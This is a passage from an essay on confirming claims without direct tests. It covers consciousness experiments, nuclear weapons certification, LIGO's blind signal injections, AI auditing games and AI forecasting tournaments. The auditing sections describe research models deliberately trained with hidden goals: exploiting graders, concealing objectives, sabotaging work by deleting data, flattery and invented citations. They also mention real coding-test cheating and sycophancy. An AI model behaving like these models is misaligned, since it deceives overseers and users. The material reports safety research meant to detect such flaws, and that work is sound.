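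They also reviewed past experiments. In their main sample, no experiment on the contents of consciousness used pleasant or unpleasant content. Even on the most generous count, only 6 of 57 did. They chose the sample by judgement rather than systematically, and they are developing their own theory, which involves some of the neglected measurements. But their main argument doesn't depend on the sample, and the Cogitate team had already acknowledged that other theories share several of the predictions.

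### How much a failed add-on should cost the core

Ferrante and colleagues warn that supporters could respond to bad results by changing their claims about brain regions and keeping the core theory. IIT could still be true if phi turned out to be highest somewhere else in the brain, and workspace theory could still be true if a different network did the broadcasting. The agreement committed the theorists only to the added claims about brain regions, because only those claims predicted anything the equipment could measure.

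That doesn't mean a failure should cost the core nothing. The cost depends on how strongly the core supported the add-on in the first place. Suppose the prediction is certain to succeed if the core and the add-on are both right, and has some fixed chance of failing otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives a simple result:

odds of the core after a failure = odds before × (1 − chance that the add-on is right if the core is right)

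If the core starts at even odds, a failed prediction has these effects:

| Chance that the add-on is right, if the core is right | Odds of the core after the failure | Probability of the core |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1:10 | 9% |
| 50% | 1:2 | 33% |
| 20% | 4:5 | 44% |

A failed prediction counts less against a theory if the experiment might have missed a real effect, as with IIT and the 12 electrodes. But the first column, the theorist's confidence in the add-on before the experiment, matters most and is easy to change after the fact. A theorist who was 90% confident in the add-on can later sincerely remember it as a tentative guess. The Cogitate group agreed in advance which predictions were more central to each theory, but it had no formula for using those judgments to reach a conclusion.

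An alignment agenda can have the same structure. If an interpretability tool fails to find a flaw planted in a model, the tool's developers can say that it was immature and that reading a model's internal computations will still expose deception. They may be right, but readers can only tell how much the failure should count against the agenda if the developers said beforehand how likely the tool was to work, assuming the agenda was sound.

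Ferrante and colleagues say the field urgently needs a formal way to combine mixed results, one that accounts for how central each prediction is, how much error each measurement contains, and whether results agree across groups of participants. Another adversarial collaboration, Intrepid, has adopted a scheme of this kind. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, the leaders of each theory register their predictions in advance, and the researchers then use Bayesian methods to compare the theories across all the project's experiments.

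The Intrepid experiment also tests a more distinctive claim of IIT, which involves the blind spot, the place in each eye where the optic nerve leaves and there are no light receptors. IIT predicts that differences in how neurons are connected will distort a person's experience of space, even when those neurons are not active. This prediction follows much more closely from the theory's core than a claim about the back of the brain does, so IIT's supporters would find it harder to explain away a failure.

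## The US nuclear stockpile: confidence without full tests

US weapons scientists, unlike consciousness researchers, could once test their work directly. On 23 September 1992 they conducted the country's 1,030th and last nuclear test (Wallace, 2018, *Developing the Annual Assessment*). The weapons have aged since then, and engineers have replaced some of their parts.

The directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, must still report every year on whether each type of weapon is safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing. According to AFSA, the US diplomats' association, they reported every year from 1996 to 2025, finishing the 2025 round in September.

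### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. They list the things that must go right for a weapon to work. For each one, they estimate how far the weapon is from failing and how wrong that estimate could be.

Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, explain the idea with a petrol engine. They were writing for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. A spark needs a certain minimum energy to ignite the fuel. Above that threshold, the energy released hardly depends on the spark, but below it the fuel doesn't burn. Engineers normally assume that a small error in an input causes a small error in the result. That assumption fails near such a "cliff", so they measure the distance from the edge instead:

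margin = nominal value − uncertainty − threshold

Suppose the ignition system should deliver 50 millijoules, the fuel needs 20, and the spark's energy is uncertain by 10. The margin is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20 millijoules, or twice the uncertainty. Whether that is enough depends on what "uncertain by 10" means:

| Meaning of "uncertain by 10" | Chance that the spark is too weak |
|---|---|
| The energy never differs from 50 by more than 10 | 0 |
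| 10 is the standard deviation of a normal distribution | About 1 in 740 |
| Half of all sparks are within 10 of 50, but the distribution has long tails (a Lorentzian) | About 1 in 10 |

A distribution has long tails if extreme values are fairly common, as when most spark plugs work almost perfectly but a few are broken. In the last row, the margin would have to be about 235 times the uncertainty for the spark to be as reliable as in the row above. An engine manufacturer can test thousands of plugs to find out which row applies, but weapons scientists have too few data on the nuclear parts, so they estimate the distribution from simulations and expert judgement.

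The ratio also depends on definitions. The National Academies, which reviewed the method for Congress in 2007 and 2008, do not subtract the uncertainty from the margin, so the same spark would have a ratio of 3 instead of 2. They also include uncertainty about the threshold. If the threshold is uncertain by 5 millijoules and engineers simply add the two uncertainties, the total is 15 and the ratio is 2. If the errors are independent and engineers combine them statistically, the total is about 11 and the ratio is 2.7. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that Livermore and Los Alamos were calculating and combining uncertainties in different ways.

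The method can still reveal problems. Eardley and colleagues saw ratios between 2 and 10 for most of the possible failures the laboratories had listed and studied. But at least one component had an unsatisfactory ratio, and the laboratory responded with a design change that would raise it but slightly reduce another part's margin.

### Failures that nobody has listed

Nobody can calculate a margin for a failure they haven't thought of. Eardley and colleagues acknowledged this but did not want worries about "unknown unknowns" to stall the work, because such worries can justify rejecting anything short of new tests. They thought designers already understood almost everything about the weapons at least qualitatively, though some of that knowledge might be lost as older designers retired. This is sensible advice for managers, but it relies on designers to judge the limits of their own understanding.

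The JASON review also proposed checking the experts by counting the past tests that had surprised them, either by failing to give the expected yield or by producing an unexpected nuclear explosion. From informal conversations with laboratory staff, the reviewers estimated that there were about 24 among nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%. (With Wallace's total of 1,030 tests, it would be 2.3%.) They suggested that a historian from outside the weapons programme make a proper count and that the government publish it.

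Eardley and colleagues compared this with the Space Shuttle. NASA had once put the chance of a fatal crash at 1 in 100,000, but the actual rate was between 1% and 2%. They thought that a count based on past space launches might have given an estimate as high as 10%, which would have been too pessimistic but proportionally much closer than NASA's.

The 2% figure may be too high for today's weapons, because some of the tests deliberately explored uncertain designs and the current weapons have had more analysis. It could also be too low, because the experts behind that record could learn from surprising test results, while today's designers have gone 34 years without a full test.

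Even a small chance of an unlisted failure can matter more than all the listed ones combined. Suppose a weapon has ten stages, each with the 1-in-740 chance of failure from the table. If the stages are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.3%. A 2% chance of an unlisted problem would be larger, and work on the ten known stages would not reduce it. The laboratories told GAO that they do not try to calculate an overall probability that the nuclear part of a weapon will work. In 2004 a science council advising the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, had seen no evidence that a method for calculating it existed, even in principle.

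### Old tests, small experiments and rival laboratories

The laboratories check their simulations against the archive of past tests. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, says that designers once had to adjust a simulation separately for each test, sometimes even within one family of designs. Now one simulation must match all the tests of a broad category of weapon, often with little adjustment. This is a harder check because designers have fewer ways to force a fit. But the check is retrospective, and no single approach yet reproduces the whole archive. The National Academies add that few past tests took place near a threshold, so the archive contains little direct evidence of where performance would drop sharply.

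Experiments on parts of a weapon fill some of the gaps. Sandia, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts, can test some of them hundreds of times, but its officials told GAO that they could not afford enough tests to rely on statistics alone. Its tests also cannot reproduce the conditions of a nuclear explosion. For the nuclear parts, scientists run smaller experiments and compare aged materials with new ones.

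The directors also hear from people whose job is to find fault. Before signing the 2018 letter for Los Alamos, Wallace heard from the laboratory's weapons managers, a "red team" of experts from all three laboratories, and a separate team at Livermore, the rival design laboratory. The commander of US Strategic Command, who is responsible for the nuclear forces, has another panel of experts and sends the president a separate assessment.

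Each director writes a separate letter, and nobody else may change it once the laboratory has issued it. The president must send each letter to Congress by 15 March, with any comments. These rules make it harder for officials to remove bad news before it reaches Congress.

These reviewers are less independent than they may appear because there is only one set of data, as Miller says. Several of them could miss the same flaw, like the ten reviewers in the earlier example.

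### What outside reviewers found wanting

The National Research Council called the method sound and valuable, but found the laboratories' list of critical stages and margins incomplete. The laboratories had not documented the method well enough for others to follow it consistently, and they made only limited use of it in the annual assessment. The council wanted them to report a margin and an uncertainty for every stage they judged critical.

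GAO had found a more basic problem in 2006. The paper that introduced the method required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly" but set no threshold. Without one, an assessor can accept whatever ratio the calculation produces. Livermore calculated a single ratio for an important stage of one weapon, but Los Alamos preferred not to, partly because it feared the military would think the method was more formal than it was.

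GAO also criticised how NNSA managed the work:

- its plans did not bring together all the research the method needed;
- its deadlines conflicted, with one document expecting completion in 2010 and another in 2014;
- it had no formal requirement for annual technical reviews;
- it had no adequate measure of progress.

NNSA had reported that the method was 10% complete at the end of the 2004 fiscal year, but its officials could not show GAO how they measured this. NNSA replied that the laboratories were already using the method effectively and that GAO had given it too little credit.

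### Schneider and Miller

In September 2025 Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, published a paper calling for new nuclear tests. He works for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that writes about nuclear deterrence. In passages that Miller quotes, Schneider compared the present approach to putting aircraft into service without ever flying them. He wrote that certification had become "a quasi-political exercise" and that "vested interests have developed at the labs".

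The argument soon became more urgent. On 29 October, President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons tests to resume, but four days later the energy secretary said the United States did not intend to conduct nuclear explosions (CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*). In November, Livermore published Miller's reply to Schneider. Miller is a former director of Livermore and helped create the programme he was defending.

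Miller's main argument is that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests". There were too few tests, and almost all used a modified weapon or unrealistic conditions, so experts had to combine the results with calculations and other experiments, as they do now.

Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon works at least 99% of the time would take 299 tests in a row without a failure. The stockpile had nine types of weapon in 2006, so testing them all to that standard would have required 2,691 explosions, more than twice as many as the United States has ever carried out.

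He also doubts that a few demonstration tests would help, because they would probably succeed and could make designers overconfident, which he considers the main risk at the laboratories. In Mayo's terms, such a test would not be very severe. If a hidden flaw made a weapon fail half the time, one successful test would only halve the odds that the flaw was there. But a failure would be highly informative, and past tests sometimes surprised the experts. Miller is right that a few tests are a poor way to measure reliability, but they could still reveal flaws.

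Miller is less convincing on vested interests. He says that in his experience the reviews were intense and independent, and that confidence rests on the credibility of the people and the integrity of the process. Schneider charges that both have been compromised, and an insider's assurance cannot settle that. Miller also says that a return to testing would "decimate" the existing assessment programme, which gives the laboratories a reason not to recommend it. But he has not always taken the convenient side. In 1992 he testified that the country was not ready for tighter limits on testing.

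Opponents of nuclear weapons had made a similar charge much earlier. Mello, Lichterman and Weida (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, called the programme a political payoff to laboratories that had resisted a test ban, and said it created artificial technical challenges to justify itself. Although they thought the laboratories were doing too much and Schneider thinks they are testing too little, both accounts describe institutions that benefit from the present arrangement.

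The unbroken series of favourable letters cannot show who is right, because the letters would be favourable either if the weapons were sound or if the process never recommended a test regardless of their condition. The detailed findings underlying the letters, such as the component with an unsatisfactory ratio, are better evidence that assessors can report problems. Miller himself recommends a mandatory outside review with access to all the classified data, and says the last one was in 1999.

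That review would be more useful if outsiders could read its conclusions. In August 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, said in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that NNSA had tried to withhold the unclassified summary of a JASON study on ageing weapon materials. The group says the study casts doubt on NNSA's claim that it urgently needs replacement parts.

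Some supporters of testing have since moved to other arguments. In *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?*, Payne (2026) says that the directors and the commander undoubtedly certify the weapons "with great care and integrity". He objects that certification covers only existing weapons, while future threats may require new ones that need testing. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2026), who works at an institute Payne co-founded, relies mainly on reports of secret Russian and Chinese tests and does not answer Miller.

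The government has given mixed signals about nuclear testing. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, endorsed the latest certification and the finding that warhead tests were unnecessary (Air Force Times, *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*). In August a State Department official said that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

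### Staying close to what was tested

Miller says the approach is valid as long as changes to the weapons are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and the margins are sufficient. Otherwise, a weapon may not perform as expected. This happened to a team he joined in 1974, whose design had new features that the available design tools could not handle.

Miller says that refurbishment so far has not made the weapons new, just as refurbishing a 1980s Chevrolet would not make it a new car. But in 2007 NNSA argued that small changes from repeated refurbishment would gradually take the weapons further from the tested designs, and it proposed a new warhead with larger margins. The National Research Council concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify such a warhead without a test if it was sufficiently "close" to tested designs. The council asked the laboratories to look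 for ways to measure that closeness.

That measurement is becoming more important. Miller says the laboratories are just starting to consider designs that differ in some details from anything they have tested, though he thinks these remain within well-tested limits. The further new designs move from the old ones, the less useful the archive is for checking the simulations. A safety case for an AI system would have the same problem if it relied on tests of earlier models.

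## Planted signals in gravitational-wave detectors and in AI audits

US weapons designers can check their simulations against about a thousand past explosions, but before 2015 nobody had directly observed a gravitational wave. Astronomers had built detectors for these waves without being sure that they would recognise a signal. To find out, a few of the astronomers secretly added fake signals to the data.

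Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space. Black holes and neutron stars (the very dense remains of dead stars) should produce them when two spiral together and merge. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for the waves with detectors at Hanford in Washington state and Livingston in Louisiana, and works with the Virgo detector in Italy. A passing wave moves a detector's mirrors by much less than the width of a proton. Many other things can also move the mirrors, and the detectors record sudden bursts of noise, called glitches, every day.

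### The Big Dog

According to LIGO, its analysts agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add fake signals, called blind injections, during the 2009–2010 observing run. The colleagues could add one, several or none. They would push on the detectors' mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave, and keep a record in an envelope until the analysts had finished.

On 16 September 2010, scientists on duty saw a "chirp" within about a minute of its arrival. It was a signal of rising pitch, like the one they expected from a merger. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they named it the Big Dog. They alerted several robotic telescopes and an X-ray satellite, which looked for an afterglow and found none, although their images covered only a small part of the region the signal could have come from.

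The analysts then spent months asking whether noise could have produced the signal. A real wave reaches both LIGO detectors within about a hundredth of a second. If analysts shift one detector's data by several seconds, any signals that still line up must do so by accident, so they can count these accidents to estimate how often noise produces a false alarm. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011), by the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, describes how they did this for the Big Dog. With 100 shifts, they could show only that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 23 years. They then applied every possible multiple of a 5-second shift to four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise. Five accidental matches were at least as loud as the Big Dog:

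200,000 years ÷ 5 = one false alarm in 40,000 years

Each of the search's six categories of event could have produced a false alarm, so the analysts divided the expected time between false alarms by six, which gave about one in 7,000 years. The search covered about half a year of data, so the chance of such a false alarm during it was about 7 in 100,000.

All five accidental matches paired the Big Dog's own signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. If the signal was real, these matches did not belong in an estimate of the noise, and without them no accidental match was as loud. But removing them would have been an exception made after seeing the result. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, says he knows of no right answer. The published figure of 7,000 years was calculated with the five matches included.

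The analysts also checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other instruments for a disturbance that could explain the signal. They found a loud glitch at Livingston nine seconds before the merger, but the signal lasted less than four seconds, so the two did not overlap. They drafted a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee reviewed the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope in front of 300 people in Arcadia, California, and another 100 watching by video, and learned that the Big Dog was a fake.

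### Errors in the fake and in the search

The analysts had thought the signal came from two black holes. The injection team had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star, and had placed them far from Canis Major. Within hours, it became clear that the injection team had made the mistakes, by using old software with an outdated model of the signal and a reversed sign for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both errors, they recovered the right values. Planting a signal can therefore reveal mistakes by the people who plant it, and a disagreement with the answer key does not prove that the searchers are wrong.

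But parts of the search did fail. *Blind Injection Studies in LVC* (端山, 2011) describes a program that looks for bursts of any shape. The program picked out the earlier glitch and missed the Big Dog, although the chirp was clearly visible once someone directed the program to it. The full burst search estimated that noise would produce a similar event about once in three years. Its threshold for a detection was once in eight years, so it reported none. The analysts also had trouble with another fake signal, which imitated a spinning neutron star for only about 20 days. Their standard programs could not detect a signal that short without different settings, but a more targeted follow-up search found it.

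The exercise tested people's judgement as well as their software. Scientists had reason to doubt that the signal was the first gravitational wave, but even those who assumed it was a fake had to treat it as real. Unlike an ordinary software test, the exercise also forced the collaboration to agree on how much evidence it needed to claim a detection, which Weinstein says it had never done before.

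One success is weak evidence of how often the search would succeed, because a search that found only half of such signals would still have had a 50% chance of passing this test. LIGO measured that rate separately by adding many simulated signals, which the analysts knew about, to the recorded data.

Neither kind of test could show whether real signals look like the model. The injection team and the analysts relied on the same theory of gravity, so an error in that theory could have made the searches miss every real wave and still find the fakes. LIGO also warned that the first real signal might be of another kind, such as a burst from an exploding star. It came in 2015 from two black holes with a combined mass of about 65 Suns. The search that found the Big Dog had only covered pairs up to 25 solar masses, partly because noise was too easily mistaken for heavier pairs, which LIGO covered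 with a separate search. The first program to pick out the 2015 signal made few assumptions about the signal's shape, an approach that had done badly on the Big Dog.

### What secret fakes cost

When that signal arrived, on 14 September 2015, LIGO's scientists remembered the Big Dog and suspected another fake. Colleagues told them that nobody had formed a blind injection team. Weinstein recalls that they still had doubts and asked to see the data channel used for blind injections, where they found nothing.

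Some people thought the GW150914 signal looked too perfect, and it had arrived while engineers were still testing the software. Evans (2015), in *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection*, explains how LIGO investigated. The detectors record a signal at many points as it passes through their control systems, so a fake added along the way would create a mismatch between the records, and nobody found one. The filters LIGO needed to inject a realistic signal were also not ready that day. Evans concludes that a fake would have required a conspiracy among LIGO's most knowledgeable people. He also thinks perfection is a poor reason for suspicion, because general relativity has a better record than LIGO's injections. The two software errors in the Big Dog injection support this point.

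*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) reports that Advanced LIGO, the upgraded version of LIGO's detectors, had no blind injections in its first observing run and that none were planned for later runs. The drawbacks of blind injections probably contributed to this decision. A secretly planted signal can take up months of analysts' time and send telescopes to search empty sky, and the mere possibility of one can cast doubt on a real discovery. Once there are real signals, they also test the whole process. LIGO still injects signals openly, for example to check how its software handles signals similar to a new candidate.

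Planted signals can cause trouble years later. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) used modern software to search LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 again. They found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007, and estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate less than once in a billion years. Only the Livingston detector had been running, and the older software could not search data from a single detector.

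The candidate ended in a sharp glitch at almost exactly the moment of the merger. Fong and colleagues suspected that someone had injected a fake signal and cut it off too early, but neither LIGO's internal records nor the public list showed an injection within four hours. They then found the signal in the channel that LIGO had used for blind injections, which controlled one of the mirrors. It was a badly made fake that nobody had documented, and it is now on the public list.

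The false-alarm estimate was correct, because noise had not produced the signal. But ruling out noise does not distinguish a real merger from a fake one, so researchers who plant signals need a complete record of them.

The Big Dog has remained useful because LIGO documented it well. At the false-alarm rate the 2010 search assigned to it, the modern software can typically find similar mergers about 3.8 times as far away. Searching that far covers about 55 times the volume, so the software should find roughly 55 times as many such mergers at that level of confidence. The comparison rests on a single signal, but Fong and colleagues had no other way to make it with the older search's published results.

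### Auditing games

An AI developer has a similar problem when it audits a new model for hidden goals. If the auditors find nothing, the model may have no hidden goals, or the auditors may have missed them. In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, describes a well-known game of this kind. The model's hidden goal was to do whatever reward models (a type of automated grader) rate highly, including by exploiting their errors. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about these errors, then trained it to exploit some of the errors. It also began to exploit others it had only read about. Finally, they trained it to keep its goal secret.

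Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three could examine its internal activity and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the goal. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts that might make the model reveal the goal, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

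Access to the training data probably made this game easier than a real audit. Marks, the study's lead author, says that an auditor who finds one of the invented documents immediately understands most of what is going on. The training data behind a flaw that arose naturally would be much less likely to include a document that explains it.

A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. The AI agents that Marks's team built can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of them found seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic has also released an open-source replication of the model from the 2025 game, so other groups can test their methods on it.

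### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 flawed models so that researchers could compare auditing tools. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models by training them on example conversations that showed it, and in others by training them on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave four versions of every behaviour.

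An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making more than 11,000 audits in total. At the end of an audit it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Its success depended a great deal on its tools:

| What the agent could use | Audits that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
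| Conversation, plus results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes many different openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that gives the model plain text to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools each used a second AI model to produce many different prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than conversation alone. In two-thirds of the audits where the agent could ask the audited model to continue plain text, it never did.

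Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. In a model that cheated on programming tests, for example, sparse autoencoders showed activity related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Similarly, the program that missed the Big Dog could show the signal clearly, but only after someone had pointed it to the right moment. Researchers would miss both failures if they tested only whether the tools could produce the evidence.

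The same tool could do very well on one behaviour and fail on another. One set of models opposed AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. In one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 of 16 with the best helpers. Fabien Roger had expected such differences in a comment on Marks's 2025 essay about measuring progress in auditing. He thought a method would usually find a given flaw either almost always or almost never, so researchers should focus mainly on building good test models. AuditBench supports his emphasis on the models, but the tool-to-agent gap is evidence against his view that researchers could learn most of what they needed without running full audits.

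AuditBench does not measure false alarms. Every model has a planted flaw, and the agent is not penalized for making nine wrong guesses. LIGO's analysts knew how often noise alone would look like a signal. To learn the same about an audit, researchers would also have to run it on models without planted flaws. Those models may have natural flaws, so some apparent false alarms could be correct.

### A blind test of a real audit

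Anthropic audits its new Claude models before releasing them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of that audit on five models. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. The other two had no such training.

An AI agent first tested all five models. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which were the saboteurs. He identified all five correctly, which someone flipping a coin for each model would do one time in 32. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

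The agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they did not stand out in the averages because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. Bowman found these conversations by reading the ones with the highest scores. As with the Big Dog, testing the whole process showed which step had failed.

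But Bowman knew that he was playing a game, while LIGO's analysts knew only that a signal might be fake and had to do the same work as for a real discovery. A developer could bring its auditors closer to that situation by occasionally including a deliberately flawed model in its ordinary audits without telling them. The developer would then need to keep better records than LIGO did in 2007.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

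LIGO had a well-tested theory of what a merger's signal should look like, and it eventually had real signals to compare with the planted ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of the flaws that arise naturally in AI models. If planted flaws are easier to find, auditors who do well on them may still miss natural ones.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, provide evidence that some planted flaws are too easy to detect. They studied 33 models that researchers had trained further on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They gave ordinary web text to each model before and after the extra training, and compared its internal activity on the first few words. For the model trained on baking, the difference pointed to baking even though the text was unrelated. When they added that difference to the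 model's activity during unrelated chats, the model wrote text similar to its training material.

An AI agent with these clues was more than twice as good as agents that could only talk to the models at identifying the general purpose of the extra training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A developer could compare versions of its own model in the same way, but ordinary training covers so many subjects that a natural flaw would probably stand out less.

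AuditBench provides similar evidence. The best tool, which gives a model plain text to continue, found 87% and 83% of the behaviours in the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58%, so it must have found only about 31% in the models that had learned from conversations. The tool probably works so well on the document-trained models because they have learned to produce documents about their own flaw. Models with natural flaws are unlikely to have learned from such documents.

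The difference matters when auditors find nothing. Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound or flawed before an audit, and the auditors never mistake a sound model for a flawed one. The table uses three of AuditBench's success rates to show how much doubt should remain:

| If auditors find natural flaws as often as | Flaws they find | Chance of a flaw when they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The best tool did on the easiest models | 87% | 12% |
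| Tools did on average on the easiest models | 51% | 33% |
| Tools did on average on the hardest models | 22% | 44% |

On the hardest models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than about two percentage points. Someone who had tested the tools only on the easiest models would have been far too confident in them.

One response is to make planted flaws more realistic. Minder and colleagues mostly removed the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training material, although some models then learned the planted material less well. They cannot rule out that other artificial signs remain. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future system. This reduces the risk of choosing a tool that works on only one kind of planted flaw,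 but all the kinds could still differ from natural flaws in the same way.

Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones in some respects. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, while a model with a natural flaw might not be. In Anthropic's blind test, the other two models misbehaved so much that the saboteurs were harder to identify. Treutlein and colleagues say that finding the saboteurs would have been trivial if the other two had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models. So the success rate on planted flaws is not necessarily an upper limit on the rate for natural ones.

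The most direct reply is to show that the same tools find flaws nobody planted. The Anthropic agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also found natural ones in Claude 4, including a tendency for conversations to drift into expressions of spiritual bliss. But that tendency was visible in conversation, so finding it is only weak evidence that the agent could find a goal that a model keeps hidden.

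Marks proposed testing auditing tools on flaws discovered after release. These could include Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating on coding tasks and the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Researchers could then check whether the tools that do best on planted flaws also do best on these. If so, researchers would have more reason to trust scores on planted flaws, but only for the kinds of flaws that people eventually notice.

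## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreement about AI

Forecasters have to wait to learn the right answer, whereas researchers who plant a flaw in a model know it from the start. But forecasters can ask questions that planted flaws can't answer, such as how capable AI will be in 2030. Several groups have collected numerical forecasts about AI since 2022, and enough time has passed to score some of them.

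### Scoring a forecast

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events that will clearly either happen or not happen by a set date. Organisers often use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores:

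- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens;
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If they think an event is 70% likely, they can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and a worse 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing experts in the 1980s, after noticing that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the average expert did little better than guessing, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big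 theory. In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues found a small group of volunteers who were consistently accurate, and called them superforecasters.

Most of this evidence comes from questions about world politics that had answers within two years, while forecasts about AI risk often look ahead to 2100.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, argued about them and revised them, and the organisers rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

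The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group changed its forecasts much over months of argument.

The Brier score is almost no help in deciding whether experts or superforecasters were right about extinction, because nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, and the scores will barely differ if humanity survives. If it survives until 2100, the median expert will score 0.0009 and the median superforecaster about 0.00001. By Bayes' rule, survival would raise the odds in the superforecasters' favour by only about 3%.

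Some critics thought the tournament had the wrong experts. McCluskey (2023), a participant, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers. McCluskey also admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI, because he had forgotten that smart people still considered it mostly hype.

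### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
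| Top score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Top score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results aren't independent, because the rapid improvement of language models could explain all of them. If they amount to one surprise, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1, rather than the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

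The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. The experts may simply have expected new technology to arrive faster, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

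Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula. The experts in Tetlock's 2005 study had done no better against such formulas.

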